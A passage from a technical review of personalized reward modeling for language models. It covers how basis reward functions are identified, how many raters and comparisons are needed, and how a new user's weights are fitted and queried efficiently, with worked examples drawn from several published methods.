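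When K = 3, each person's reward is a point inside a triangle whose corners are the three basis functions, and the person's weights set how close the point is to each corner. The data determine the points, but any larger triangle containing them fits the data equally well.

The constraint narrows the ambiguity. Doubling φ_1 alone is no longer possible, because each person's weight on it would halve and their weights would no longer sum to one. Many rotations are also ruled out because they would make somebody's weight negative. If people's weights vary in every direction that the constraint allows, K(K − 1) of the K² numbers in R remain free within limits, or 20 of 25 when K = 5.

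### Conditions that make the basis unique

Researchers in non-negative matrix factorization, which splits a table into factors without negative entries, have studied when the corners are unique. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reviews this work and some related problems, including the case where only the weights must be non-negative. One application is remote sensing, where the light from each pixel of an image mixes the spectra of the materials on the ground in proportions that sum to one. Working out the materials' spectra from the pixels is the same problem as working out the basis functions from people's rewards.

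The best-known condition is separability, which requires that for each basis function, some user has a weight of 1 on it and 0 on the others. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces the idea to remote sensing, where researchers call it the pure-pixel assumption: for each material, some pixel contains only that material.

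Separability alone doesn't determine the basis functions. The two people with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy it, but ψ_1 and ψ_2 fit equally well. We also need a rule for choosing among the bases that fit. The minimum-volume rule selects the smallest simplex that contains everyone's reward function (a segment for two basis functions, a triangle for three). Under this rule we would choose φ_1 and φ_2, because ψ_1 and ψ_2 are 1.25 times as far apart. Fu and colleagues stress that the same data can have a unique factorization under one rule and not under another.

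With the minimum-volume rule, a weaker condition than separability is enough to determine the basis functions. For K = 3, the possible weight vectors form a triangle, and a circle inside it touches each side at its midpoint. The weights are "sufficiently scattered" if the polygon around people's actual weights contains this circle and a second, technical condition excludes borderline cases. Fu and colleagues report a proof from 2015 that the smallest basis is then unique, apart from the order of the functions. The theorem allows the functions to take negative values, so it fits LoRe's form of the model.

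This condition requires each basis function to have at least K − 1 people whose weight on it is exactly zero, but it doesn't require anyone to be a pure type. Zero weights are natural for pixels, since a photograph of a desert contains no grass. It is less obvious that some people's preferences don't depend on a given basis function at all. Checking the condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

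LoRe doesn't use the minimum-volume rule, so the theorem doesn't apply to its published objective. Adding the rule would be possible but awkward, because the theorem assumes that we know the table of rewards exactly, whereas real data consist of noisy choices. One would have to balance fit against volume, which Vu Thanh calls nontrivial. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) studies the more modest question of when some factors are unique even though others aren't. But it assumes that both factors are non-negative, and basis functions can take negative values.

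Fu and colleagues' comparison of topic models gives an idea of what can go wrong. Two methods each found five topics in 1,683 news articles. One method, which had a guarantee of uniqueness under mild conditions, separated a White House scandal, a car workers' strike, a space shuttle mission, a basketball final and a school shooting. The other, which had no known guarantee, spread words about the scandal over several topics.

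*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* keeps the simplex constraint and describes each function as a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality. Its method, VRF, computes a person's weights from their distance to K reference points, one per function, and penalizes reference points that are too close together. The penalty acts on the reference points rather than on the functions, so it isn't a minimum-volume rule.

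VRF's loss may do more to reduce the ambiguity, although its purpose is to account for uncertainty. It makes a prediction less confident when the functions with weight for a person score a pair differently. Suppose φ_1 scores the first response higher by 2 and φ_2 scores the second higher by 2. For a person with weights (1, 0), LoRe and VRF both give the first response a probability of 0.88. With ψ_1, ψ_2 and weights (0.9, 0.1), LoRe's probability is still 0.88, but VRF's falls to 0.81. VRF's loss can therefore distinguish between two bases that have the same LoRe loss, though this doesn't guarantee that a single best basis exists.

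### What non-negative weights cost

With K = 1, the simplex constraint forces every user's weight to be 1, so LoRe becomes an ordinary reward model that gives all users the same preferences. With more basis functions, users can differ, but if every basis function scores A above B, the model still can't represent anyone who prefers B.

Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 artificial users, each with positive weights on some of ten concepts and negative weights on others. Users disagreed on 37% of the distinct response pairs. The table shows accuracy on new prompts, averaged over three random seeds.

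| Model | Functions | Held-out pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 1 | 0.509 |
| RBD | 1 | 0.890 |
| LoRe | 2 | 0.888 |

LoRe with one function was close to chance, and a second function brought it level with RBD. Eldagla and colleagues' explanation is that LoRe can use a scoring direction v for one function and −v for the other. Someone with weights (w_1, w_2) then has the reward direction (w_1 − w_2)v, which can point either way. They add that this direction can be any multiple of v, which is true only if the weights don't have to sum to one. Under the simplex constraint, w_1 − w_2 lies between −1 and 1, but this makes no difference for a fixed group of users because v can be as long as necessary.

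A single function with signed weights (K = 1) predicts 89% of the artificial users' choices, so despite the ten concepts, these users differ mainly in whether they like or dislike one combination of qualities. A population that splits this way makes the constraint look as harmful as it can be.

In general, the constraint requires at most one extra function to represent the people in the training data. K + 1 corners are enough to enclose any finite set of points in K dimensions, just as a triangle can enclose any finite set of points in a plane. This is why LoRe needed a third function for Ana, Ben and Carla. The constraint may be more limiting for unseen users, because no permitted weights reproduce the reward of a new person who lies outside the triangle. This can happen to someone with ordinary tastes who chooses unusually consistently, because simplex weights can't scale up the whole reward.

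Allowing negative weights made little difference when RBD was fitted to real choices. Eldagla and colleagues fitted 200 people from Community Alignment with K = 1 and five random seeds, and only 13 of the 1,000 resulting weights were negative. But they strongly penalized personal deviations, which discourages negative weights, so this is weak evidence about how many people want the opposite of what the majority wants.

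### Using only what R leaves unchanged

The simplest remedy is to report only quantities that are the same for every R. Eldagla and colleagues report the population direction Aᵀw̄ and each person's direction Aᵀw_u, and avoid drawing conclusions from single rows of A. A different R can make a row more or less similar to a direction for politeness, for example, without changing any prediction. Two people's directions in the embedding space can also be compared safely, unlike their weight vectors, which depend on R.

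The data can still determine a quantity poorly even if R leaves it unchanged. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people from Community Alignment into two halves and fitted each half separately. The two population directions had a cosine of 0.37, but their scores on new pairs had a correlation of 0.92. The first half's direction predicted the second half's choices with an accuracy of 0.670, compared with 0.672 for the second half's own direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, quite different directions can rank real responses in much the same way. The comparisons therefore determine the shared reward's scores on typical responses much better than its direction.

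### Fixing the axes with varimax

If we need separate axes, for instance to try to name them, we can choose them by a rule. Eldagla and colleagues propose subtracting the average from the personal deviations Aᵀδ_u and finding the principal axes by singular value decomposition. The first axis is the direction in which people differ most, and each later axis is the direction in which they differ most at right angles to all the earlier ones. The researchers then apply a varimax rotation, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser published in 1958.

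Varimax looks for axes on which each person has a few large scores and many scores near zero. Write z_ik for person i's score on axis k, and n for the number of people. Among all rotations, varimax chooses the one that maximizes

Σ_k [ (1/n) Σ_i z_ik⁴ − ( (1/n) Σ_i z_ik² )² ]

which is the variance of the squared scores on each axis, added up over the axes. Suppose four people have scores of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The squared scores on each axis are two ones and two zeros, with a variance of 0.25, so the total is 0.5. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, every squared score is 0.5 and the total is 0. Varimax therefore keeps the original axes.

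Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, argue that the data can reveal a factor model's axes unless the underlying factors follow a normal distribution. Statisticians have long objected that the chosen axes can't mean anything, because rotating them doesn't change how well the model fits. A cloud of independent, normally distributed scores with equal variances is round, so it looks the same from every angle. Any other distribution of independent scores gives the cloud a shape that can reveal the axes.

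Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax recovers the true axes, apart from their order and sign, when the scores are independent and have heavier tails than a normal distribution, meaning a kurtosis above 3. A score that is exactly zero for more than five-sixths of people always meets this kurtosis condition. Varimax therefore works best when most people are indifferent to most axes. The minimum-volume theorem also relies on people with zero weights.

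If people's scores are close to normally distributed, varimax may need a very large sample. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sufficient sample size, one term of which grows as 1/(κ − 3)², where κ is the kurtosis. Lowering the kurtosis from 4 to 3.1 makes this term 100 times larger, though it isn't clear that such a large sample is necessary.

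The axes also depend on the embedding, since stretching one of its coordinates would change which direction has the most variation, even if the predictions stayed the same. The method requires real differences between people. Eldagla and colleagues found that the deviations they fitted to Community Alignment carried no reproducible information about individuals, so principal axes computed from those deviations would mostly describe noise, with or without varimax.

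## How many raters and how many basis functions does the model need?

A model learns its basis functions from a limited number of raters and then has to work for other people. Someone with a budget for 1,000 comparisons could collect 50 from each of 20 raters, or one from each of 1,000. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on a model's error that is relevant to this choice, and used simulated users to test whether accuracy behaves as the bound suggests.

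### The bound for m raters with n comparisons each

Suppose we draw m raters at random from a population and each one judges n random comparisons. For a given model, let L_S be its average loss on these mn comparisons and L_D its average loss over the whole population. Barreto and colleagues cap the loss and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

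|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1/3m) [ g + √( g² + 18gm (V_within/n + V_between) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within is the variance of the loss between one person's comparisons, averaged over people. V_between is the variance between people in their average loss. When m is large, the right-hand side is close to its leading term:

√( 2g ( V_within/(mn) + V_between/m ) )

A rater's average loss can be unrepresentative because of the comparisons they happened to judge or because they are unusually easy or hard to predict. Asking each rater more questions reduces only the first kind of variation, while adding raters reduces both. With m raters judging n comparisons each, the variation within people shrinks as mn grows, but the variation between people shrinks only as m grows.

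Take V_within = 0.2 and V_between = 0.05.

| Raters (m) | Comparisons each (n) | V_within/(mn) | V_between/m | Leading term, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 0.000002 | 0.0025 | 3.2 |

The first three rows each use 1,000 comparisons in total, but the error term is 3.3 times as large with 20 raters as with 1,000 raters. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons from the same 20 raters barely reduces it. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each rater provides only one (n = 1).

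V_between measures how much the model's performance varies across people, so a personal model that predicted everyone equally well would have a V_between of zero even if their tastes were completely different. Personalization can therefore reduce the need for many raters by lowering V_between, although it also makes the model more complex.

That complexity matters because the bound above applies to a model chosen in advance, while training picks the model that fits the raters best. For a trained model, Barreto and colleagues replace g with ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of models needed to approximate every model that training could produce. Doubling N adds only 0.69 to this term, but their general estimate of N has an exponent equal to the number of users times the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. For text, that exponent is far larger than any possible number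 of raters, so the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative for a loss that always lies between 0 and 1. They also prove a tighter bound for logistic regression on embeddings, whose extra terms shrink with the number of raters but don't depend on n. These results show how the error depends on m and n, but not how many raters to recruit.

### Why one comparison per rater is too few

One comparison per rater is too few to learn each rater's K weights. Let f be the preferred response's basis function scores minus the rejected response's scores in a rater's only comparison. If we set the rater's weights to a large multiple of f, the model gives the rater's choice a probability close to 1. This is true for any basis functions that score the two responses differently.

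If every rater has made one comparison, the joint loss can approach zero with almost any basis functions, so training does not favor good ones. This also holds for up to K comparisons per rater if their difference vectors are linearly independent, because K weights can produce any K reward differences. A rater's choices constrain the functions only when the rater has made more than K comparisons, unless a penalty, a shared term or the simplex constraint restricts the weights.

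Real data can contain fewer comparisons per user than the model needs. PRISM's participants held only 5.7 conversations each on average, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. LoRe's training data from PRISM averaged about four comparisons per participant, too few even for five basis functions (K = 5).

The bound assumes that we sample raters with replacement, so we can draw the same person many times even when n = 1. In a small population, everyone would eventually contribute enough comparisons to determine their weights, but in a population of millions, we would draw hardly anyone twice.

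To extend the bound to unseen users, Barreto and colleagues treat adaptation as part of the model. For each person, the model first collects some comparisons and fits the person's weights to them, and only then makes the prediction that counts towards the loss. n excludes the comparisons used for fitting. If fitting takes 30 comparisons, each rater has to supply at least 31, so 1,000 comparisons are enough for only 32 raters, rather than 1,000 who each give one. In practice, RFM's training instead keeps a table of the raters' weights and updates them along with the functions.

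It therefore seems best to recruit many raters but collect clearly more than K comparisons from each. There is little direct evidence on how many are enough. In one of VRF's tests, on judgements of summaries from the TL;DR dataset, the same raters supplied either 100 or 150 training comparisons each. Going from 100 to 150 raised an ordinary reward model's accuracy on unseen users from 59.0% to 60.4%, while LoRe's stayed at 61.0%. Results varied by about 0.6 points between random seeds, so this is only weak evidence that LoRe had already learned most of what it could from those raters.

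### Simulated users with 13 likes and dislikes

To vary the number of raters and how much they disagree, Barreto and colleagues invented users whose tastes they knew exactly. They wrote programs to compute 13 features of a prompt and response:

- the response's length, average sentence length and average word length
- its proportions of vowels and punctuation marks, and how often consecutive words alliterate
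- its proportions of adjectives, adverbs, verbs and nouns
- the proportions of its words that are synonyms of words in the prompt, antonyms of them, or the same words

Each of the 13 features is rescaled and centred on its median. A simulated user either likes or dislikes each feature, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. The user scores a response by adding the values of the features they like and subtracting the values of those they dislike, then prefers the response with the higher score. Each user likes each feature with probability p. On average, two users differ on 42% of the features at the default of p = 0.7 and on 50% at p = 0.5.

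RFM, built on Gemma 1.1 2B, learned its basis functions from the choices of 60 raters on UltraFeedback, without being given these features. The researchers then fitted weights for 500 users not included in training and measured how well the model predicted their choices on new prompts. The baseline was the same Gemma model trained as an ordinary reward model.

RFM's accuracy on the 500 unseen users improved as the number of raters rose from 20 to 100. This is consistent with the bound, but it doesn't test the advice to prefer many raters with few comparisons each. Barreto and colleagues lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters, so each rater supplied about the same number of labels in every run, and the run with 100 raters used five times as many labels as the run with 20. No run came close to one label per rater, either. With the default settings, 60 raters supplied 192,000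 labels, or 3,200 each.

Both models lost accuracy as users' tastes diverged, but the baseline lost much more than RFM, which lost almost none with 32 or more basis functions. In another test, the raters' value of p differed from that of the unseen users, as could happen if a company's annotators were more uniform than its customers. This hurt both models, but the baseline much more.

**Comparisons from the new user.** The table gives RFM's accuracy with K = 32. The baseline, which needs no comparisons from the new user, scored 62.6%.

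| Comparisons used for adaptation | Accuracy on unseen users |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 70 | 78.4% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five comparisons or fewer, RFM was less accurate than the model that ignores who is asking. Barreto and colleagues point out that many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes can explain a handful of choices. RFM also has no shared weights to use as a starting point for a new user, whereas a model like RBD could start at the population direction. Most of the gain came within the first 30 comparisons. The accuracy at 30 has a 99% confidence interval of almost 8 points either way, so the small improvements after that are uncertain.

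**Number of basis functions.** The simulated users' rewards depend on 13 features, so 13 basis functions could represent them exactly. But RFM needed at least 32 to be robust to disagreement, and it performed well with 128. With 128, every rater could have their own function, yet the model evidently still learned something that carried over to new people. The paper doesn't explain why more than 13 functions helped. Extra functions may make gradient descent easier, or compensate for features that the network computes inaccurately.

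These users are much easier to predict than people. They never contradict themselves, and their tastes are exactly a weighted sum of the 13 features, each of which matters to every user. The experiment shows that RFM can learn shared features from choices alone when such features exist.

### Alternatives with ten comparisons per user

Barreto and colleagues compared RFM with other ways of using ten comparisons from a new user.

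| Method | Accuracy on unseen users |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, not adapted | 62.6% |
| Ordinary reward model with its last layer refitted for each user | 62.9% |
| Frozen Gemma with a small 3-layer network learned during adaptation | 55.4% |
| The same with 5 layers | 52.4% |
| RFM with K = 32 | 70.5% |

The second row is the most informative because, like RFM, it fits personal weights to fixed features. Apart from the number of features, the only difference is that the ordinary model learned its features without knowing which rater made each choice. Barreto and colleagues conclude that such features can't capture how people differ. They may well be right, but the refitted layer has 1,024 weights per user and RFM has 32, so part of the gap could come from fitting too many weights to ten choices. Reducing the 1,024 features to 32 before fitting the weights would separate the two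 explanations.

Even with 100 comparisons per user, the small networks reached only 57.1% and 56.2%, probably because they had too many parameters to learn.

The researchers also put a user's ten choices into the prompt of a large language model and asked it to judge the next pair. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both released in 2024, scored no better than chance. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models ignored the examples and relied on their own judgement of quality, which had little to do with vowels or alliteration. To check this, they created a user who always preferred the response that GPT-4 had rated as more helpful. Gemini correctly predicted 63.4% of this user's choices without examples and 62.0% with ten, and GPT-4o predicted 63.9% with ten. The examples made no useful difference even when the models' own judgement was relevant. Newer models may make better use of examples,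 so the result is weak evidence of how RFM would compare with prompting today.

In a test with only four simulated raters, RFM had no clear advantage over variational preference learning (VPL), which uses a neural network to compute a description of a person from their earlier choices. Each rater cared about just one of helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and the same four appeared in training and testing. RFM's accuracy was 61.6%, against a published 61.5% for VPL, though the two evaluations differed slightly.

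### Reward models in place of users

In the experiments above, the researchers had decided what users care about. To avoid this, they used existing reward models as raters. Each had learned from human judgements, so its preferences reflect those of some group of people. Eight public reward models ranked the responses in UltraFeedback, and ten had already scored those in PersonalLLM, another collection of prompts and responses.

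Reward models usually agree with each other, so Barreto and colleagues kept only the pairs that split the eight models 5–3 or 4–4. They trained RFM on seven of the models, adapted it to the eighth with 50 comparisons, and repeated this with each model held out in turn. In most cases, RFM matched or significantly outperformed both the ordinary reward model and the version with a refitted last layer.

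The basis functions thus transferred to an unseen "user" even though only seven or nine raters had contributed to them. But the test excluded pairs on which the models mostly agree, and a single shared reward does best on those pairs, so RFM's advantage would be smaller on ordinary data.

Barreto and colleagues conjecture that RFM would gain more with real individuals than with reward models, because a reward model averages out differences between many people. But individuals are less consistent than reward models, which makes their weights harder to estimate. The experiments by Barreto and colleagues can't show which effect is larger, and Eldagla and colleagues' results on real choices do not support the conjecture.

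### Choosing the number of basis functions

More basis functions allow the model to represent more kinds of people, but every user then has more weights to estimate. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this trade-off on their version of PRISM, in which GPT-4o plays the participants. They gave the model 40 answers from each new user and varied K. Performance improved up to about six functions and gained little after that. (They measured it by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.)

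A standard approximation shows why adding basis functions eventually stops helping. If we fit K weights to n answers by maximum likelihood, errors in the weights raise the expected loss on a new comparison by about K/(2n). Each additional function therefore adds about 0.0125 to the expected loss with 40 answers and 0.05 with 10. A function that would lower the loss by 0.02 if everyone's weights were known exactly improves predictions for people who give 40 answers but makes them worse for people who give 10. The best K depends on how many questions new users will answer as well as on how varied their preferences are.

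The approximation assumes many answers and no penalty on the weights, so it doesn't set a hard limit. RFM reached 70.5% with 32 weights and ten answers. It adapted the weights in small gradient steps, which can change them only along the ten answers' difference vectors, and the learned functions probably overlap a good deal. For both reasons, the number of directions that matter can be much smaller than K.

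Shenfeld and colleagues suggest a way to estimate K before training. They sort the singular values from PReF's SVD, which measure the size of each pattern, from largest to smallest. The values fall steeply and then flatten, and the bend, or elbow, indicates how many patterns stand out from the noise. On their PRISM data, the elbow matched the K at which performance levelled off.

This heuristic takes little compute, but like PReF's starting point it needs overlapping judgements. It can also miss tastes that few people share. A taste's singular value grows with the square root of the number of people who share it, so a taste held by 10 people out of 1,000 has a singular value only a tenth as large as an equally strong taste held by all of them, and could easily be indistinguishable from noise. Because GPT-4o made the choices, six may be the number of ways GPT-4o varies its answers when it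 plays different people, rather than the number of ways people differ.

Counting the qualities people care about doesn't give K either. Eldagla and colleagues built their artificial users from ten concepts, yet accuracy stopped improving at K = 4. The twelve concepts from which they chose the ten overlap in the embedding. They count as only 5.2 on a measure that would equal 12 if their directions were perpendicular and equally important. Barreto and colleagues, by contrast, needed at least 32 functions for 13 features.

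Published values of K vary accordingly. Shenfeld and colleagues used six functions for PRISM and eight for their 84 invented people, while VRF's illustration of its learned preferences on PRISM has eight. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports using the official defaults for its comparison, with 16 functions for PReF and eight for LoRe. A default is a poor guide if the new data has fewer answers per person. Eldagla and colleagues found that, on real choices, LoRe's accuracy fell as K rose above 1, while RBD's stayed level from K = 1 to K = 20. RBD's personal deviations contributed almost nothing there, so one function was enough to hold everything useful the model had learned.

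## How are a new person's weights found from a few comparisons?

For a new person, the basis functions stay fixed and only the K weights have to be found. Suppose Dana, who supplied no training data, answers n comparisons with difference vectors f_1 to f_n (preferred response minus rejected). The model assigns answer i the probability σ(w·f_i), where w is Dana's weight vector. Finding the weights that make her answers most probable is ordinary logistic regression with the difference vectors as inputs.

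### Logistic regression with a penalty

The loss to minimize is

J(w) = Σ_i log(1 + e^(−w·f_i)) + (λ/2) Σ_k w_k²

The first term is the negative log-likelihood, and the second is a penalty on large weights, with a strength λ that the developer chooses. With the basis functions fixed, the loss is convex in w, and a λ above zero gives it exactly one minimum. Shenfeld and colleagues use this objective for PReF, but their printed formula adds the penalty to the log-likelihood instead of to its negative. Maximizing that expression would reward large weights, and minimizing it would favor weights that make Dana's answers improbable. The penalty has the right sign for a loss, so they presumably ran the version above.

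Without a penalty, there is often no best-fitting set of weights for a few answers. If some weights reproduce all of Dana's choices, doubling them makes those choices even more probable, and the weights can be doubled without limit.

Suppose Dana's first comparison is the pair about sleeping before an exam, and she picks response A, which leads by 2 on detail and trails by 1 on warmth. So f = (2, −1). Start from w = (0, 0) with λ = 1 and take one step of Newton's method, which divides the slope of the loss by its curvature:

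1. At zero weights the model gives her choice a probability of 0.5. The slope of the loss is −(1 − 0.5)f = (−1, 0.5), so the weights should move in the direction of f.
2. The curvature along f is 0.5 × 0.5 × (2² + 1²) from the answer and 1 from the penalty, which makes 2.25.
3. The new weights are (0.5/2.25) × (2, −1), or about (0.44, −0.22).

More steps take the weights to the minimum at (0.47, −0.24), where the model gives her choice a probability of 0.76. A weaker penalty would move the weights further.

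Bose and colleagues fit a new user of LoRe with the same logistic loss, but with the simplex constraint in place of the penalty. The problem is still convex, and the constraint keeps the weights from growing without limit. But with a single comparison, the loss is lowest when all the weight is on whichever basis function most favours the chosen response. Dana's weights would jump to (1, 0) after one answer, as though she cared only about detail.

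### What should the penalty pull towards?

Dana's fitted weight on warmth is negative, although she may well like warmth. She only chose a thorough, slightly dry response over a short, kind one. The smallest weights that fit this choice are a positive weight on detail and a negative weight on warmth.

The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, where every response has a reward of zero and every comparison a probability of 0.5. This is a poor guess for a new person, because most people prefer a relevant response to an irrelevant one, and a model trained on many people has already learned this. It makes more sense to pull towards the population's weights w̄, much as RBD does in training, by replacing the penalty with (λ/2) Σ_k (w_k − w̄_k)². Someone who has made no comparisons then gets the shared reward. In Bayesian terms, this penalty corresponds to assuming that people's weights follow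 a normal distribution around w̄ with variance 1/λ.

The average weights of Ana, Ben and Carla are (0.33, 0.83). Using these as the centre changes what we learn from Dana's one answer:

| Centre of the penalty | Dana's weights after one answer | Predicted probability that she prefers a response two points warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0.47, −0.24) | 0.38 |
| Population average | (0.84, 0.58) | 0.76 |

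If Dana's tastes matched Ana's, with weights of (1, 0.5), the true probability would be 0.73. The population centre, w̄, works well here because all three people like warmth. It would help little in a population whose tastes cancelled out, because w̄ would be close to zero. A person with very unusual tastes would start further from their true weights at w̄ than at zero.

### Choosing the next question

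Dana's answer gave us information about one direction only. Any change to her weights along (1, 2), such as adding 0.1 to detail and 0.2 to warmth, leaves w·f the same, because the extra detail and the extra warmth cancel for that pair. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss, called the Hessian, captures this:

H = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) f_i f_iᵀ + λI

Here p_i is the fitted probability of answer i, and I is the identity matrix. High curvature in a direction means that the loss rises quickly as the weights move that way from the minimum, so the weights are more certain in that direction. At Dana's fitted weights with the penalty centred on zero, the curvature is 1.9 along (2, −1) but only 1 along (1, 2), where all of it comes from the penalty. Dana's weights are therefore least certain along (1, 2), and the next two responses should differ in that direction.

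For a candidate pair with difference vector f, the uncertainty in the reward difference is proportional to √(fᵀH⁻¹f). For some possible next pairs it is:

| Lead of the first response (detail, warmth) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.24 |
| (0, 2) | 1.90 |
| (2, −1), the same as the first question | 1.62 |
| (1, 1) | 1.38 |

The score also depends on how much the responses differ. Repeating the first question scores higher than asking about (1, 1) only because its responses are further apart.

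Suppose we ask Dana about a pair that differs by (1, 2), and she picks the response that scores higher on both qualities. Her estimated weights become (0.71, 0.24). Her weight on warmth is no longer negative, and her weights are now in the same order as Ana's. If she had picked the other response, her weights would be (0.24, −0.71).

PReF selects questions by this rule. Shenfeld and colleagues define the uncertainty of a pair as the largest error that its predicted reward difference could have, over all the weights that are still plausible given the answers so far. To say which weights are plausible, they take a result from a 2020 paper by Faury and colleagues on logistic bandits, which are problems where a program repeatedly chooses an option and gets a yes or no. If the difference vectors have a length of at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true weights w* satisfy

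√( (w* − w_t)ᵀ H(w*) (w* − w_t) ) ≤ γ_t

in every round t at once, where w_t is the current estimate and γ_t grows roughly as K log(t/δ).

H is evaluated at the unknown weights w*, so the plausible region has an awkward shape and is hard to search. Shenfeld and colleagues evaluate H at the current estimate w_t instead. This turns the region into an ellipsoid, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest error for a pair is √(fᵀH⁻¹f) times the ellipsoid's radius.

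The drawback is a far larger radius. Their bound grows with e^K, which is about 400 for six basis functions, and the proof in their appendix gives an exponent that also increases with the number of rounds. A region that large rules out almost no possible weights. The radius doesn't affect which question is chosen, as they point out, because it multiplies the uncertainty of every pair equally. PReF's theory therefore supports the ranking of the questions, but we can't use it to decide when Dana has answered enough of them.

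The rule also doesn't account for how predictable the answer is. A new answer adds p(1 − p)ffᵀ to the Hessian, which is 0.25ffᵀ if the model gives Dana's two possible answers even odds, but only about 0.02ffᵀ if it gives one of them a 98% chance. If the penalty is centred on zero, this does no harm at first, because the model predicts even odds for any direction that hasn't been asked about. Later on, or from the start if the penalty is centred on the population, the rule could waste questions whose answers the model can already predict.

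### Where the pairs come from

If we fix the length of f, the best difference vector is ν, the direction in which H has the least curvature. Existing responses may not include a pair that differs along ν, but PReF can generate one. It uses an algorithm that steers a language model's output towards a given reward without retraining the model. The targets are basis scores of ν/2 for one response and −ν/2 for the other.

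These targets are stricter than necessary, because only the difference between the responses' scores has to equal ν. Comparisons don't fix the functions' zero points, so for some prompts there may be no pair of responses with scores centred on zero, even when a pair with the right difference exists at another level.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared carefully selected questions with random ones, using GPT-4o to answer for simulated users. Fifteen selected questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The researchers also gave 15 selected questions to each of 28 volunteers, who were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. The volunteers then preferred personalized responses to ordinary ones 67% of the time. None of them answered random questions, so this test doesn't show whether selection reduces the number of questions real people need to answer. Human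 answers are noisier than GPT-4o's, and a pair of responses built to be extreme along one direction could seem odd to people.

Which question looks best also depends on which of the equivalent bases training happened to produce. If we multiply the detail function by ten, Dana's first pair becomes (20, −1) and the least certain direction becomes (1, 20). In the old units, that is a difference of 0.1 in detail and 20 in warmth, so we would ask her about warmth alone. This happens because the penalty on a weight of 1 is the same for every function, whatever the function's scale.

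One remedy is to penalize a person's weights for being far from the average, relative to how much people differ. The penalty becomes (λ/2)(w − w̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(w − w̄), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training users' weights. If the basis changes, Σ changes with it, so the fitted reward and the ranking of candidate pairs stay the same. Using Σ would also improve the first question, which PReF picks at random. Among Ana, Ben and Carla, the weight on detail has a variance of 0.39 and the weight on warmth only 0.06, so it's better to start with a pair that differs mainly in detail. With real data, Σ would be computed from noisy estimates of people's weights.

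### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (October 2026) tested how much such a prior matters when a robot starts with some knowledge of one particular person. The reward is again a weighted sum, but of features that people have named, such as the distance from a coffee cup to a laptop. The person first demonstrates the task. People can't attend to everything at once, so someone may steer carefully round the laptop while paying little attention to how close the cup gets to a bystander. The usual method fits weights to the demonstrations and uses the result as the prior for choosing questions. This prior can give high confidence to a wrong weight for the bystander, and the robot then uses its first questions to correct the mistake.

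Merker and colleagues sort the features into three groups before asking anything. An earlier method of theirs detects poorly taught features from the variation in the demonstrations, and a language model flags features that are irrelevant to the task. They then edit the prior, which is a normal distribution over the weights:

- For well-taught features, it keeps the mean and the certainty that came from the demonstrations.
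- For poorly taught ones it becomes flat, so that only the person's answers determine these weights.
- Irrelevant features get a mean of zero and little room to move.

The robot picks the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. Unlike PReF's criterion, this one accounts for how predictable the answer is. Nearly all the uncertainty is now about the poorly taught features, so the robot asks about those features without needing a special rule to do so.

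They tested this with simulated people in two scenes, leaving one or two features poorly taught in each of 20 configurations. The edited prior led to a reward 13.0% higher on average than the standard method's after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain in any configuration was 30.8%, after four questions. Most of the benefit seems to come from deleting the misleading information. Setting only the irrelevant features to zero helped less, and so did keeping the old prior and choosing questions about the poorly taught features. The method depends on sorting the features correctly, because when it misclassified a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it deleted good information and started from a worse position.

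The robot can also explain each question by naming the feature it is unsure about and asking the person to concentrate on it. In a study with 12 participants, both the edited prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found the questions easier with an explanation but did not significantly prefer having one. Some disliked being told to judge by one feature when they wanted to balance several. The simulations suggest this objection has merit, because when one feature was poorly taught, explanations helped at first and then made the learned reward worse. Answers about the bystander alone contain no information about how much the bystander matters compared with the laptop.

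The researchers gave the participants their objectives and told the robot which feature was poorly taught. The study therefore shows that people can communicate a known goal more efficiently this way under favourable conditions. The edited prior applies directly to language models, where it would stay broad wherever training users disagree. The explanations don't transfer because they refer to features by name, and learned basis functions have no names.

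### Meta Reward Modeling: learning where to start

Neither the centre w̄ nor the strength of the penalty has to be set by hand. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, presented a method in January 2026 that learns starting weights w_0 from which one or a few gradient steps are enough. They call it Meta Reward Modeling, and it adapts a general technique from 2017, model-agnostic meta-learning, in which a program practises adapting to many small tasks. Here each training user is a task:

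1. Split the user's comparisons into a small support set and a larger query set. Cai and colleagues put 10% in the first and 90% in the second.
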